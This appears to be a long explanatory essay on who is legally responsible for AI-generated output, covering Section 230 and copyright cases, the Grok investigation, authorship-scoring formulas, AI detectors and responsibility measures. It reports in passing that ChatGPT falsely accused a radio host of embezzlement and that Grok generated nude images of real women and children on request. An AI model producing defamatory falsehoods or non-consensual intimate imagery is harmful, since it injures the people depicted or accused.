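In 2003 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, found Matchmaker.com immune over a fake dating profile because a user had supplied the answers, although the site had supplied the questionnaire. Daily Journal's *Major court cases over the past 30 years involving Section 230* sets that ruling beside *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), which concerned a service for finding flatmates. Before people could use the service, they had to select their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children from menus. The Ninth Circuit held that a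 site loses immunity if it "contributes materially to the alleged illegality of the conduct". The compulsory menus met that test because the alleged illegality was housing discrimination. The site kept its immunity for an open comments box, where users wrote whatever they liked.

Both sites wrote the questions, and their users supplied the answers. The test is whether the site's part helped to make the content unlawful, regardless of how much each side contributed. A site that loses immunity can still win the case, as Roommates.com did in 2012 when the same court decided that fair-housing law doesn't apply to choosing a flatmate.

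For generated text, the test leads to different results for two similar requests. Suppose the analyst who wrote the warehouse report tells her drafting tool to write that a named rival falsified its temperature logs, which is untrue. The accusation is hers, and the tool supplies only the wording, which looks like editing. If she instead asks why the rival has been losing customers, and the tool invents the claim about the logs, the unlawful part came from the tool. The software firm could hardly argue that someone else provided it, except by pointing to the millions of people whose writing went into the training data, none of whom wrote that sentence.

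Courts have had few chances to decide whether Section 230 immunity covers a chatbot's own statements, because AI companies have mostly not claimed it. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* found no court that had explicitly extended the immunity that far. Character.AI did not invoke it when Megan Garcia sued over her son's death. One commentator told Fortune (2025) that this was a sign such companies doubt the defense would work.

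OpenAI won a defamation case in Georgia in May 2025 even though the accusation at issue came entirely from its model. A journalist had asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and it falsely described the radio host Mark Walters as accused of embezzlement. Walters lost partly because the journalist had seen the warnings about errors and did not believe the claim, and partly because Walters had suffered no harm.

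The newest rulings concern advertising tools. In *Bouck v. Meta* (March 2026), people who lost money through fraudulent advertisements on Facebook and Instagram argued that Meta's AI tools helped make the ads. A federal court in California let claims for negligence, unjust enrichment and aiding fraud go ahead, according to 43(B)log's *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026). Meta allegedly took part "by literally generating, using artificial intelligence, the images and text", as quoted in Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026).

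The court in *Bouck* could have stopped at material contribution, but it also accepted that the ads might be Meta's own creation, which would expose Meta to liability as the speaker and not just as a helper. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at Katten, call this step unprecedented. Still, a scammer has to supply the fraudulent offer, and a tool that only brightens the picture adds nothing false. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* contrasts *Bouck* with a 2024 ruling that X kept its immunity when it used AI to moderate posts, and notes that the *Bouck* court gave no fixed rule for how much AI help is too much.

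### Whose hand is on the copier

Under American copyright law, infringement doesn't require intent, so on a strict reading every server that a pirated file passes through would infringe. In *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom* (1995), a judge avoided this result by requiring "some element of volition or causation", as quoted in the National Law Review. The judge ruled that Netcom's computers did not meet this requirement by automatically storing a user's infringing posts.

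Lawyers call this the volitional-conduct requirement, and the ruling AI companies favour most is *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008). The cable company Cablevision let customers record programmes on its central computers. The federal appeals court in New York held that the customer who pressed "record" made the copy, even though Cablevision had built and housed the system and supplied the channels. Spencer West's *Is Perplexity's 'no volition' copyright strategy a clever legal shield* describes how Perplexity, an AI search company, cited the ruling in its dispute with the *New York Times* to argue that its system only carries out what a user types.

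The analogy with the recorder is weaker than it seems. The New York court contrasted the recorder with video on demand, where the company selects each film in advance. A firm that picks its training data and builds a model that can reproduce it is arguably closer to the film service, and the Munich judges took roughly this view. In the Ninth Circuit, a copyright owner can show volition by proving that the defendant selected the material, instigated the copying, or exercised control beyond the general running of its service. This gives the Hollywood studios that sue there a possible argument, if they can prove the facts.

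Students uploaded a nursing-exam publisher's materials to Quizlet, a study site whose AI tools run on models from OpenAI and Google. In *Barkley v. Quizlet*, the court accepted the students' direction of the tools as a defence to the claim of direct infringement, as Thompson Coburn's *Education Platform Liability in the AI Era* explains. Quizlet had not trained any model on the materials, so its tools had nothing to copy until students uploaded them.

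No court seems to have made a final ruling on volition in the suits against image generators. The closest any has come is a May 2026 decision involving MiniMax, which makes the video and image tool Hailuo AI. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. alleged that the tool's outputs contained costumes and background details "beyond what was specified in the prompt", according to Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026). The studios' lawyers had generated these outputs. The judge refused to dismiss the claims of direct infringement and of inducing users to infringe, because MiniMax had advertised the tool with the studios' own characters. At that stage he only had to find the allegations plausible.

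The studios' case against Midjourney has gone on longer without settling the point. The studios argue that Midjourney itself makes the copies, and that it is liable even if a court finds that its subscribers make them. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the parties were still working out how Midjourney would hand over its training data.

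The fallback claim became harder to win in March 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *Cox v. Sony*, a music-piracy case against an internet provider. Under the ruling, a company is liable for contributing to its users' infringement only if it intended or induced that infringement, and knowledge alone is not enough (Digital Watch, *US Supreme Court narrows ISP copyright liability, sharpening focus on intent*). Midjourney asked for judgment on that basis in July, saying it had never encouraged infringement (MLex, *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims*, 2026). The studios reply that *Cox* still allows claims over deliberate promotion.

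*Cox* therefore makes the volition question more important. If the user makes the copy, a company that knows about the infringement and does nothing may escape liability, unless it advertised the infringing use or had enough control over its users and profited directly from their infringement. The Hangzhou platform, which lost because it should have known, would have had a good chance of winning in the United States.

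Midjourney's defenders question whether an output infringes copyright before a user does something with it. In Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation*, the lawyer Randall McCarthy compares a generated picture to an unfinished painting. This argument helps a user who later changes the picture more than it helps a company that has already delivered a recognisable character to a paying customer.

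### X blames the people who prompted Grok

In early January 2026, Elon Musk's social network X put responsibility on users who had been asking its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress women and children in photographs. X's safety account announced that "anyone using or prompting Grok to make illegal content" would face "the same consequences as if they upload illegal content", as quoted in PinkNews' *Ofcom makes 'urgent contact' with X over Grok generated child abuse material* (2026).

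Holding the prompters responsible is fair but incomplete. Someone who uploads a clothed photograph of a real woman and asks for her clothes to be removed has specified what makes the result unlawful. But the company's model produced the unlawful image, whereas someone who uploads an unlawful image to a platform already has it.

Ofcom, the UK's online-safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain itself. On 12 January it opened a formal investigation into whether X had met its duties under the Online Safety Act to protect people in the UK from illegal content. Those duties apply whoever is to blame for an image, so punishing the prompters would not fulfil them. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UK media watchdog opens formal investigation into X* reports that X answered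 the BBC's questions about the investigation by pointing to the same statement about prompters.

Three days later, X said it had introduced measures to stop the Grok account from making intimate images of people. Ofcom (2026) welcomed this and kept the investigation open, and no decision appears to have followed. The measures help X's case by reducing the harm, but they also suggest that X could have blocked such requests earlier.

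### Where the unlawful element came from

In nearly all these disputes, it matters how specific the prompt was and how much of the unlawful element was already in the model, though the legal labels and results differ.

| Dispute | What users supplied | What the company supplied | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEMA v OpenAI | A song's title | The lyrics | Company liable; appeal pending |
| GEMA v Suno | Lyrics, title and style | The melody and harmony | Company liable; not final |
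| Ultraman, Hangzhou | Pictures of the character | A base model, training tools and a home-page display | Platform liable as a contributor |
| Medusa, Shanghai | Pictures of the character | A base model and training tools | User liable, platform not |
| Barkley v. Quizlet | The copied study materials | AI study tools | Company not a direct infringer |
| Grok | A photograph and a request to undress the person | The fake nude image | X under investigation |

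A long prompt isn't necessarily more specific than a short one. The Suno prompts were as long as whole songs and still left the melody open, while a request to Grok could specify the unlawful part in three words. A user who types "Darth Vader" has deliberately chosen the character but supplied none of the expression, such as a description of his armour. A court that asks who supplied the expression will therefore look to the company, while one that asks who chose what to copy may look to the user. Law professor Sean Pager expects a user's liability to depend in most cases on the particular prompt and the user's intent, according to Pager's abstract.

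A rough way to find the source of the unlawful element is to consider what a different model would do with the same prompt. If a user pastes in a poem and asks for it in capital letters, any competent model will return the poem, so the copying is the user's. A model that had never been trained on "36 Grad" would not produce its chorus when asked for it, so that copy came from OpenAI's training. The test gives a mixed result for Grok, because many image editors could undress the person in the photograph, but one that refused such requests would not, and the company decided whether Grok would refuse.

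## Measuring the human share of a text

The European Commission can count the computing behind a modified model because chips perform a known number of operations. A person's contribution to a text has no obvious unit. If a law gave someone ownership of a report once she had contributed half of it, an examiner would need a way to tell whether she had. Researchers have tried to estimate a person's share from the prompt, records of the writing and the finished text.

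### Surprisal as a unit

The leading formula comes from *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024). It uses surprisal, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. The model gives each possible next word a probability, and the word's surprisal is the negative logarithm of that probability. A word with a probability of 1 has a surprisal of zero, and less probable words have higher surprisal. A text's surprisal is the sum of the surprisals of its words (strictly, its tokens).

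Suppose the analyst who wrote the warehouse report asks her drafting tool for a section on Rotterdam. Without her prompt, the model might give "Rotterdam" a probability of 1 in 1,000 at some point in the text, which is a surprisal of 6.9 units. With the prompt, the probability might rise to 1 in 2, or 0.7 units. Her prompt has removed 6.2 of the 6.9 units, and the formula counts those as hers. For a whole text it is:

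human contribution = 1 − I(y | x) / I(y)

The person's share of a text y written from a prompt x is scored as 1 − I(y | x)/I(y), where I(y) is the text's surprisal without the prompt and I(y | x) is its surprisal with the prompt. If the surprisal is 100 units without the prompt and 40 with it, the score is 1 − 40/100 = 0.6, so the person gets 60% of the credit. Someone who pastes in a finished essay and asks for better commas should score close to 1, because the prompt makes nearly every word predictable, while someone who asks for "a poem" should score close to 0.

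The calculation needs the model's probabilities, which services such as ChatGPT don't release to users. Xie and colleagues therefore also tried two open models as stand-ins for six different text generators, and the scores were still in the expected order.

### The evidence for the formula

To test the formula, the researchers collected 2,000 examples each of scientific abstracts, news articles, patent abstracts and poems. They then had models produce new versions from less and less material. The models first polished the original text, then wrote from a summary, then from a title, and finally, except for the poems, from a subject of a few words. The scores fell at each step, as they should.

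Three annotators also judged each of 1,500 pairs of prompts and outputs, choosing which one of the pair had the larger human contribution. The majority agreed with the formula 95.93% of the time.

That is a high figure, but the annotators saw only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, and most of the disagreements were over pairs less than 0.2 apart. A legal threshold would matter most in close cases. If the line were at 0.5, an examiner would have to distinguish a text at 0.48 from one at 0.52, and the experiment provides no evidence that anyone can.

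The instructions also gave the annotators the formula in words, defining human contribution as the information in the person's input relative to the total information in the output. The high agreement shows that people can apply this definition consistently, but not that they would have chosen it. Since the annotators only ranked the texts, their rankings don't show whether a score of 0.6 means that a person contributed 60% of anything.

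The scores are also high enough to be a problem. In a later test on 300 of the same news items, one model wrote articles from the titles alone, and the articles scored 0.55 on average. The titles in the news data are about nine words long, so under a majority test, someone who typed a nine-word headline would count as having contributed most of the article.

A person's score can also change when her work doesn't. Xie and colleagues found that the same title scored lower when the model wrote a longer text or when they raised the model's temperature, the setting that makes its choices more random. Both results follow from the definition, since the text contains more that the prompt doesn't explain. But a user could cross a threshold by asking for 300 words instead of 600, and a company could push all its users below one by raising the temperature, a setting they never see.

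### Scoring a text without its prompt

Often nobody has the prompt. Xie and colleagues' second formula estimates the smallest contribution that a person must have made for a model to produce the text. It replaces the surprisal with the prompt by a fixed allowance per token, based on how surprising a model's outputs usually are when the prompt is known. For the open model Llama-3 the allowance is about 0.55 units:

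minimum human contribution = 1 − 0.55 / (average surprisal per token)

A text that averages 1 unit per token scores 0.45. One that averages 0.5 scores slightly below zero, which means a model could plausibly have written it with almost no help. This version agreed with the same annotators on 92.87% of the same pairs.

A score computed from the text alone can only give a minimum for the human share, because a person could have written every word of any text and asked a model to repeat it. Someone who writes plain, predictable prose herself will get a low score, so a low score is not evidence that an author used AI.

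### Eight random codes

In *Likelihood Is Not Authorship* (October 2026), Amin, Lu and Yin showed how easily a user can raise the score. They added eight random identifiers unrelated to the story, such as "PX-7A9-A11" and "244.6 ms", to a prompt and told the model to copy them into its news article. A model can hardly guess such a string without the prompt but can copy it almost perfectly when the prompt includes it, so the formula gives the person nearly full credit for the string.

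Seven models each wrote and scored articles for the same 300 news items, 2,100 in all. Articles written with the codes scored 13 to 27 points higher, on a scale of 100, than articles the same model wrote from the title alone. On a smaller set of items, adding the codes to a title raised the score more than replacing the title with a summary of the article's key ideas did.

Different articles might differ in other ways, so the researchers also scored each article twice, with and without the identifiers in the recorded prompt. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the articles averaged 0.85 with the full prompt and 0.15 with the identifiers hidden. Across the seven models, the average drop ranged from 0.51 to 0.84, and the score fell for 2,097 of the 2,100 articles.

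The difference between the two prompts could easily arise in practice, because commercial tools add standing instructions, templates and database passages to a user's request. A company that runs a model can log everything the model received, but a teacher or registrar may see only what the user typed. If the warehouse analyst's tool adds 500 words of its maker's trade vocabulary to her prompt, someone scoring the full log would credit her with the software firm's work.

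The version that needs no prompt has the same weakness. Adding eight codes to the end of an article raised Llama's estimate of the minimum human contribution from 0.36 to 0.68 on average, because the codes are rare. That formula gives a page of random characters a score above 0.9.

### Why rare strings get the credit

Amin and colleagues explain the result with an identity that holds exactly for any text. If someone divides a text into parts, the score of the whole is a weighted average of the scores of the parts:

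score = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Each φ is the score of one part, and each w is that part's share of the total surprisal without the prompt. The length and importance of a part don't affect its weight. In the researchers' example, the body of an article has 400 units of surprisal and scores 0.40. A line of codes at the end has 100 units and scores 0.95, because the prompt almost determines it. The codes have a fifth of the surprisal, so the article scores 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.51. Adding the codes raises the score by 11 points, past one half, without changing the body.

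The identity also implies that adding a part pulls the total towards that part's own score. Padding with codes therefore helps a weak contribution most and does nothing for a text that already scores as high as the codes. For Llama, the gain disappeared at a score of about 0.84, roughly the level of a polished human draft.

An evaluator could try to ignore identifiers, but names, quotations, real measurements and any other rare strings that a prompt makes easy to copy also raise the score. If the analyst pasted in the addresses of 40 warehouses, her score would rise sharply. The addresses might well be the most useful part of the report, but US copyright doesn't protect facts.

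The formula can also give a misleading score when nobody is trying to cheat. In GEMA's case against OpenAI, ChatGPT reproduced the chorus of "36 Grad" when a user asked for it. Suppose the chorus has 80 units of surprisal without the request and 4 with it, because the model has memorised the song. The user's score would be 0.95, although the lyrics came from OpenAI's model. The formula measures how much a prompt narrows down the output, and a short request can do that by asking for text the model has memorised.

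Amin and colleagues had each model score its own articles, which may have exaggerated the effect of exact strings. An editor would probably notice a row of random codes, and in pilots with one model, subtler tricks such as requiring rare words gained little or nothing. Xie and colleagues had tried similar tricks and found that their formula resisted them. The more serious problem is that the formula rewards useless and useful information in the same way.

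Xie and colleagues warned against equating their score with creativity or authorship. They also urged caution in copyright cases, where editing, selecting and compiling AI text may count, because the score leaves these out. The US Copyright Office gives credit for selection and arrangement but not for prompts alone, so the formula mostly measures what the Office disregards. The score and the Office's approach match at the highest level of human input, where a person's own draft survives in the output.

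### What no transcript can show

A better formula would still have to rely on a record of the prompt and the output, and that record doesn't show who wrote the prompt. Suppose one analyst spends a week working out the argument of a report, then pastes her notes into a model and asks it to polish them. Another gets an argument from a different chatbot and pastes it into the first model with the same request. If they happen to paste identical text, the two records will be identical too.

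Amin and colleagues derive from this a limit on every method that uses only the transcript. If the first analyst's true contribution is 0.8 and the second's is 0, any such method must give both the same number because their transcripts are identical. The number with the smallest worst-case error is 0.4, which is off by 0.4 for each of them. In general, the worst-case error is at least half the difference between the contributions that could have produced the transcript. A stronger model can learn which history is more common, but it can't determine which one happened.

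This limit concerns the worst case. If an employer knew that hardly any of its staff used a second chatbot, its estimates could be quite accurate on average. But a registrar or judge has to decide about one applicant, who may have a financial reason to use one. The ladder experiment happens to illustrate the problem. GPT-3.5 wrote the summaries that stood in for human input, and the formula gave them full credit, as it would have if a person had written them.

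### Records of the writing

Amin and colleagues conclude that claims about who contributed what need evidence of how the text was written, such as authenticated logs and revision histories. The simplest such evidence is a count of the words that came from accepted AI suggestions. In *Who Owns the Text?*, Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026) asked 176 people to do three professional writing tasks, two of them with an editor that suggested one sentence at a time and logged every suggestion the writer accepted. The researchers estimated that 28–30% of the words in the AI-assisted drafts came from those suggestions.

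This kind of percentage has a clearer meaning than the surprisal score, but it is a poor guide to how the writers saw their work. When the editor imitated writers' own styles, the AI share rose by about five percentage points, and the writers' sense that the text was theirs also rose, by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale. The percentage also leaves out what writers did with the ideas. A writer who rejects a suggestion but makes the same argument in her own words has an AI share of zero.

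Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *Authorship Drift*, tried to catch some of this rephrasing. They had 302 people write an argumentative essay with a chatbot and compared each finished essay with everything the chatbot had said, leaving out passages where it only repeated the writer. They used shared three-word sequences to detect copying and embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings, to detect rephrasing. But an essay may resemble the chatbot's answers because both are about the same question. The comparison also misses help from any other chatbot the writer consulted.

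Keystroke logs show when text was added, even if nobody recorded its source. *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?* (Davalos and Zhang, 2026) reanalysed 1,447 sessions in which people wrote stories and essays with suggestions from GPT-3, an early language model. AI insertions averaged 68 characters, compared with 36 for the writers' own bursts of typing. Of the AI characters that writers accepted, 93% were still in the final document. Programmers in a separate data set kept only 14% of accepted code suggestions intact.

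A program that sorted the sessions only by pauses, bursts and deletions often confused writers who had used several AI suggestions with writers who had used few or none. But it was nearly perfect at finding sessions in which someone pasted in 90–98% of the document and then made light edits. It wrongly put only one of the 1,447 real sessions in that group.

However, Davalos and Zhang simulated the pasting sessions because no public data set contained any, so their program was finding a pattern they had specified. They do cite an earlier study of real people copying out essays, though, which reached 99% accuracy. When a cheat pasted in smaller chunks, their program still caught them 82.5% of the time. A cheat who retyped the AI's text at a natural pace would escape any test based on timing alone. Honest writers can also look like cheats if they dictate, paste in a template or draft in another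 program. Davalos and Zhang would use a flag from the program to start a conversation with a student, never as proof of misconduct.

Rewording a chatbot's output matters differently in copyright and patent law. A writer who puts a chatbot's argument in her own words has a good claim to copyright in those words. Patent inventorship depends on who conceived the idea. If an engineer types up her own description of a design produced by a model, a keystroke log will show that she typed it but not who conceived the invention.

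Software can also sign a record cryptographically, so that nobody can alter it later without detection. Schnell (2026) points out in *Who Wrote This?* that a signed record can still be incomplete. A signed file from a word processor can't show what the writer was reading on another screen. Some AI companies also hide watermarks in their models' text. These show that a model took part, but not whether the person delegated the work or collaborated.

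### What a detector's percentage means

Most people who want to know whether someone used AI have only the finished text. They paste it into a detector, which returns a figure such as "98% AI-generated". According to Schnell, this figure could be the probability that AI wrote the text, the proportion of sentences that resemble AI writing, or a raw score that the software has converted to look like a probability. Someone who contributed 2% of a text is in a very different position from someone with a 2% chance of having written all of it.

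Even a true probability depends on how common AI text is where the detector is used. In Schnell's example, a detector catches 95% of AI essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If 100 of 10,000 essays are by AI, it flags 95 of them and 495 of the 9,900 human essays, so only 16% of the flagged essays are by AI. If half of the essays are by AI, 95% of the flagged essays are.

The overlap between human and AI writing limits how accurate any detector can be. If a text is equally likely to come from either source, the lowest possible average error is half the overlap. For example, if the two distributions share 10% of their probability, even the best detector is wrong 5% of the time. Longer texts usually contain more evidence, which can reduce the overlap, while paraphrasing can increase it.

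Schnell cites a 2023 study in which Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays that non-native speakers had written without AI. On average, the detectors flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-generated. After the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary, the rate fell to 11.6%, so the essays were more likely to pass as human-written once AI had edited them. Schnell contrasts this with a study by Jiang and colleagues, who built detectors specifically for graduate-admission essays, got near-perfect results and found no bias against non-native writers.

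AI-text detectors have improved a lot since 2023. In 2025 Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago found that Pangram, a commercial detector, made very few errors on longer passages that were wholly human or wholly AI-generated. Mixed text is harder to classify. Pangram's own researchers reported that year that a model trained to recognise AI editing scored about 90 out of 100 when sorting texts into human, AI and mixed. The score was F1, a measure that combines false alarms and misses.

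Sorting a text into the right category is much easier than getting the percentage right, because measuring the error in a percentage requires knowing the correct one. If a person writes a paragraph and a model rewrites every sentence, the AI share could be 100% by wording or 0% by argument. For Schnell's own article, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Pro suggested structures, found literature and drafted some passages, while he chose the problem, corrected the mathematics and rewrote most sections. A reader could not have worked out this history from the prose without his account.

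### *Shy Girl*

The horror novel *Shy Girl* shows what can happen when an estimate of a book's AI share becomes public. Mia Ballard self-published it in February 2025, Hachette released it in the UK that November, and its Orbit imprint planned an American edition for April 2026. Max Spero, Pangram's founder, ran the book through his software, which rated it 78% AI-generated. According to The Week's *Shy Girl and the ‘uncertain new era’ of AI books*, the *New York Times* also analysed the book with several detection tools and found gaps in logic, melodramatic adjectives and too many groups of three. Soon after the newspaper presented its evidence to Hachette, the publisher cancelled the American edition. It also pulped the remaining British copies, according to an opinion piece in Fortune (2026).

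The *Fortune* writer's description of this as a major deal "gone on a percentage" is probably too simple. Readers had complained about the prose for months (Publishers Weekly, 2026), and the publishing reporter Jane Friedman stresses that their complaints came before the detector's score. In its statement, Hachette cited its commitment to "original creative expression and storytelling" and did not mention a number. The detector seems to have confirmed an existing suspicion, which a newspaper's interest then made hard to ignore.

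Ballard said that she had written the book herself and that a friend who edited it had used AI without her knowledge. Even if the 78% was accurate and meant 78% of the words, it wouldn't show whether Ballard or her friend had added them, or how much of the plot was hers. Schnell separates four claims: that a text resembles AI writing, that AI produced it, that a particular person used the AI, and that this person broke a rule. Each claim needs its own evidence, and a detector can help with only the first two. Wall (2026), in *A popular horror novel was pulled over AI concerns*, notes that there is no consensus on how the book was written.

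Friedman says most authors and their organisations, including the Authors Guild, don't trust AI detectors. She doubts that any large commercial publisher routinely used them on manuscripts at the time, though some publishers used them to start a conversation with an author. This seems a reasonable use, provided the author can offer more than a denial in response.

In two later disputes, the publishing industry asked for records instead. In July 2026, agents withdrew a novel by Jerry Falade, a doctoral student in Texas, from a deal worth over $2 million, telling publishers they could no longer "authenticate how the manuscript fully evolved" (Plagiarism Today, *Author Loses $2 Million Book Deal Over AI Allegations*, 2026). Falade said he was innocent, but his agent said he had given conflicting answers about AI (KERA, *SMU student loses book deal worth over $2 million*, 2026).

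The Quebec novelist Thélyson Orélien denied using AI and began compiling evidence of how he had written his book, but later gave up, according to *Quebec author abandons effort to document novel’s origins amid AI allegations* (Glorieux, 2026). A few days later his publisher, Boréal, said that the metadata of some documents (the details that software stores about a file) showed AI use. Boréal cut ties with him and will not reprint the book, according to *Publisher cuts ties with Quebec author after finding evidence of AI use* (Glorieux-Stryckman, 2026). Metadata can be much stronger evidence of AI use than a style score, but it may not reveal whether the AI wrote a chapter or corrected the spelling.

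Falade lost his deal because his agents could not confirm how he had written the book, though no one had published proof that he used AI. An honest writer who overwrites the same file every evening would also struggle to show how a book was written. Rachel Noorda, who studies the book industry, asked *Publishers Weekly* how authors who haven't used AI will prove it when accusations become common. Dated drafts would help, but writers who didn't expect an accusation may not have kept them.

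### What a registrar or a court could use

The US Copyright Office requires an applicant to identify what she wrote, selected or arranged. It doesn't ask for a percentage, so a surprisal score or a detector's report wouldn't help her. A revision history can show what she contributed to each passage, just as Kent Keirsey's video showed what he contributed to his picture. A detector's figure might lead an examiner to question an application that doesn't mention AI, much as press coverage did with Jason Allen's. But the examiner couldn't use the figure to decide which sentences to exclude unless the detector also marked them reliably.

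| Instrument | What it could help prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Surprisal score with the prompt | A given prompt made a text easier for a given model to predict | Who wrote the prompt, and whether the predictable parts mattered |
| Surprisal score without the prompt | A text is unusual by the model's standards | Whether a person made it unusual |
| Count of accepted AI words | Which words came from one particular tool | Ideas, and text from other tools |
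| Keystroke log or revision history | When and in what order the text appeared | Whether the typist was composing or copying |
| Detector percentage | A text resembles the AI writing the detector was trained on | Which person used AI, and for what |

In an American federal court, the judge decides whether an expert's method is reliable enough for a jury to hear about it. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), one consideration is the method's known or potential error rate. A detector's maker can provide an error rate for texts that are wholly human or wholly AI-generated. The surprisal score would be harder to defend, because nobody has an independent true value of human contribution to check it against, and the opposing side could show the jury how eight random codes change it.

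Logs and drafts don't depend on a statistical method, so they are easier to use as evidence. Someone familiar with the system can explain how it made the record, and the other side can argue that the record is incomplete or forged. Logs and drafts are most useful when the legal question is about particular acts. A saved session would have given the Chinese courts the prompts they asked to see, and a dated prompt could show a patent court whether an engineer already had the solution when she consulted the model.

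A court can also question the writer. Schnell suggests that teachers ask a student why she chose an example, or have her defend her argument against a new objection. A lawyer can question an inventor or a novelist under oath in the same way. The answers can mislead, since someone who has studied a model's output carefully may answer well and a nervous author may answer badly. But if Ballard's case reached a court, her friend could testify about which chapters had gone through an AI tool, and nobody would need to rely on the 78%.

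## Whether a larger share means more responsibility

A contribution threshold makes sense only if a larger contribution brings more responsibility. Even if researchers could determine exactly how much of an output came from the base model, the fine-tuning and the prompt, a court might still decide that the party with 99% had done nothing wrong and that the party with 1% should pay for everything. Philosophers, economists and psychologists have studied how responsibility relates to a party's share, and the link is weaker than threshold rules imply.

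### How close an act came to being decisive

Two computer scientists have proposed a measure that ignores the size of a contribution. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a party's degree of responsibility for an outcome as:

1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that party's act. If the outcome already depends on it, k is 0 and the degree is 1. A party whose act didn't cause the outcome has a degree of 0.

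Their main example is an election with 11 voters. If a candidate wins 11–0, no voter could have changed the result alone. Five others would have to switch sides, making it 6–5, before one voter could change it, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, any of the six who voted for the winner could have changed the result, so each has a degree of 1. Every voter cast one ballot in both elections, but the degree for the winner's voters is six times as high in the close one.

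A single vote can sometimes decide an election. Lagnado and Gerstenberg's *A Difference-Making Framework for Intuitive Judgments of Responsibility* begins with a council race in Walton, Kentucky, that ended in a tie at 669 votes each. One candidate's wife had phoned him ten minutes before the polls closed to say she hadn't had time to vote, and he told her not to bother. One more vote would have won him the seat.

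The degrees of responsibility don't add up to 1. They total 6 in the close election and 11/6 in the landslide, and *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) warns that they don't behave like probabilities. With a cut-off at one third, all six winning voters in the close election would count as responsible, but nobody in the landslide would.

Suppose the wrong ammonia limit in the warehouse report came only from the software firm's outdated manual. The firm's degree of responsibility for the error is then 1, however little compute it used. If the laboratory had trained its model on the same manual, and either source would have been enough to cause the error, each company's degree would be 1/2. But the laboratory, the firm and the analyst each have a degree of 1 for the existence of the report. Someone therefore has to choose which outcome to assess before the formula gives a useful answer.

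The answer also depends on which hypothetical changes the analysis allows. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's rock hits it first. Her degree of responsibility is 1 if the analysis allows for Billy throwing and missing, but 1/2 if that is ruled out because his aim is perfect.

Chockler and Halpern define a party's degree of blame as its average degree of responsibility across the situations it thought possible, weighted by how likely it thought each one. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one has a live bullet, but none of them knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

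In court, what a party should have known may matter more than what it believed. Suppose the Viennese firm believed there was a 2% chance that its fine-tuning would remove the advice to ask a pharmacist from an answer to someone like Helena. Judged by that belief, its degree of blame is 0.02. If it had put her question to both models 100 times, it would have found the advice missing from 80 of the fine-tuned model's answers and five of the original model's, and its degree of blame would be about 0.75. Helena's lawyer would argue for the higher figure. The size of the fine-tuning run would not affect either one.

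Both definitions deliberately leave out intentions and the alternatives open to each party, which moral judgement would have to include.

### A fine-tune with 1% of the compute and half the harm

Chockler and Halpern's formula can't be used to divide a bill, because the degrees of responsibility it assigns don't sum to one. Economists have a method that can, the Shapley value. It gives each party the average amount that party adds when the parties join one at a time, taken over every possible order.

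Suppose Helena's €200,000 loss resulted from both companies' work. The laboratory's model had enough information about drugs to sound confident, and the firm's fine-tuning removed its caution. The laboratory used 99% of the compute and the firm 1%, but neither contribution would have hurt anyone without the other.

| Order of arrival | The laboratory adds | The firm adds |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, then firm | €0 | €200,000 |
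| Firm, then laboratory | €200,000 | €0 |
| Average | €100,000 | €100,000 |

Each company's share is half. It would still be half if the laboratory had used 99.99% of the compute, because the harm depends on the combination of their contributions.

An equal split looks natural here only because the two cases are symmetric. In the test results from Helena's case, the original model leaves out the referral in 5 answers out of 100 and the fine-tuned model in 80. If the laboratory comes first, it adds 5 unsafe answers and the firm adds 75. If the firm comes first, it adds none, because it has no model to train, and the laboratory adds all 80. The laboratory's share of the unsafe answers is therefore 6% if it comes first, 100% if it comes second and 53% on average.

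The 6% follows the order in which the companies worked, which seems the best reason to prefer it. But then a party's share depends on when it acted, and whoever acts last gets credit or blame for everything the earlier work made possible. When contributions interact, better measurement can't find the true percentage because there isn't one, just as nobody can say how much of a field's area comes from its length.

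The shares also depend on who counts as a party. If the firm rented its computers from a hosting company and couldn't have trained the model without them, three parties were necessary and each gets a third. The firm's share falls from 50% to 33% even though it did nothing differently, and it no longer exceeds a one-third threshold.

Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, recommend the Shapley value for cases where the usual legal test fails. That test asks whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act. In one case, two campers each leave a fire burning, and the fires merge and destroy a lodge that either fire would have destroyed alone. Under the usual test, neither camper caused the loss. In another, three people lean on a parked car and push it off a mountain, though any two could have done it.

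| Case | Would the result have changed without this party? | Degree of responsibility | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model and fine-tune, both needed | Yes | 1 each | 1/2 each |
| Two fires, either one enough | No | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| Three people and a car, any two enough | No | 1/2 each | 1/3 each |
| 6–5 vote | Yes | 1 for each winning voter | 1/6 each |
| 11–0 vote | No | 1/6 each | 1/11 each |

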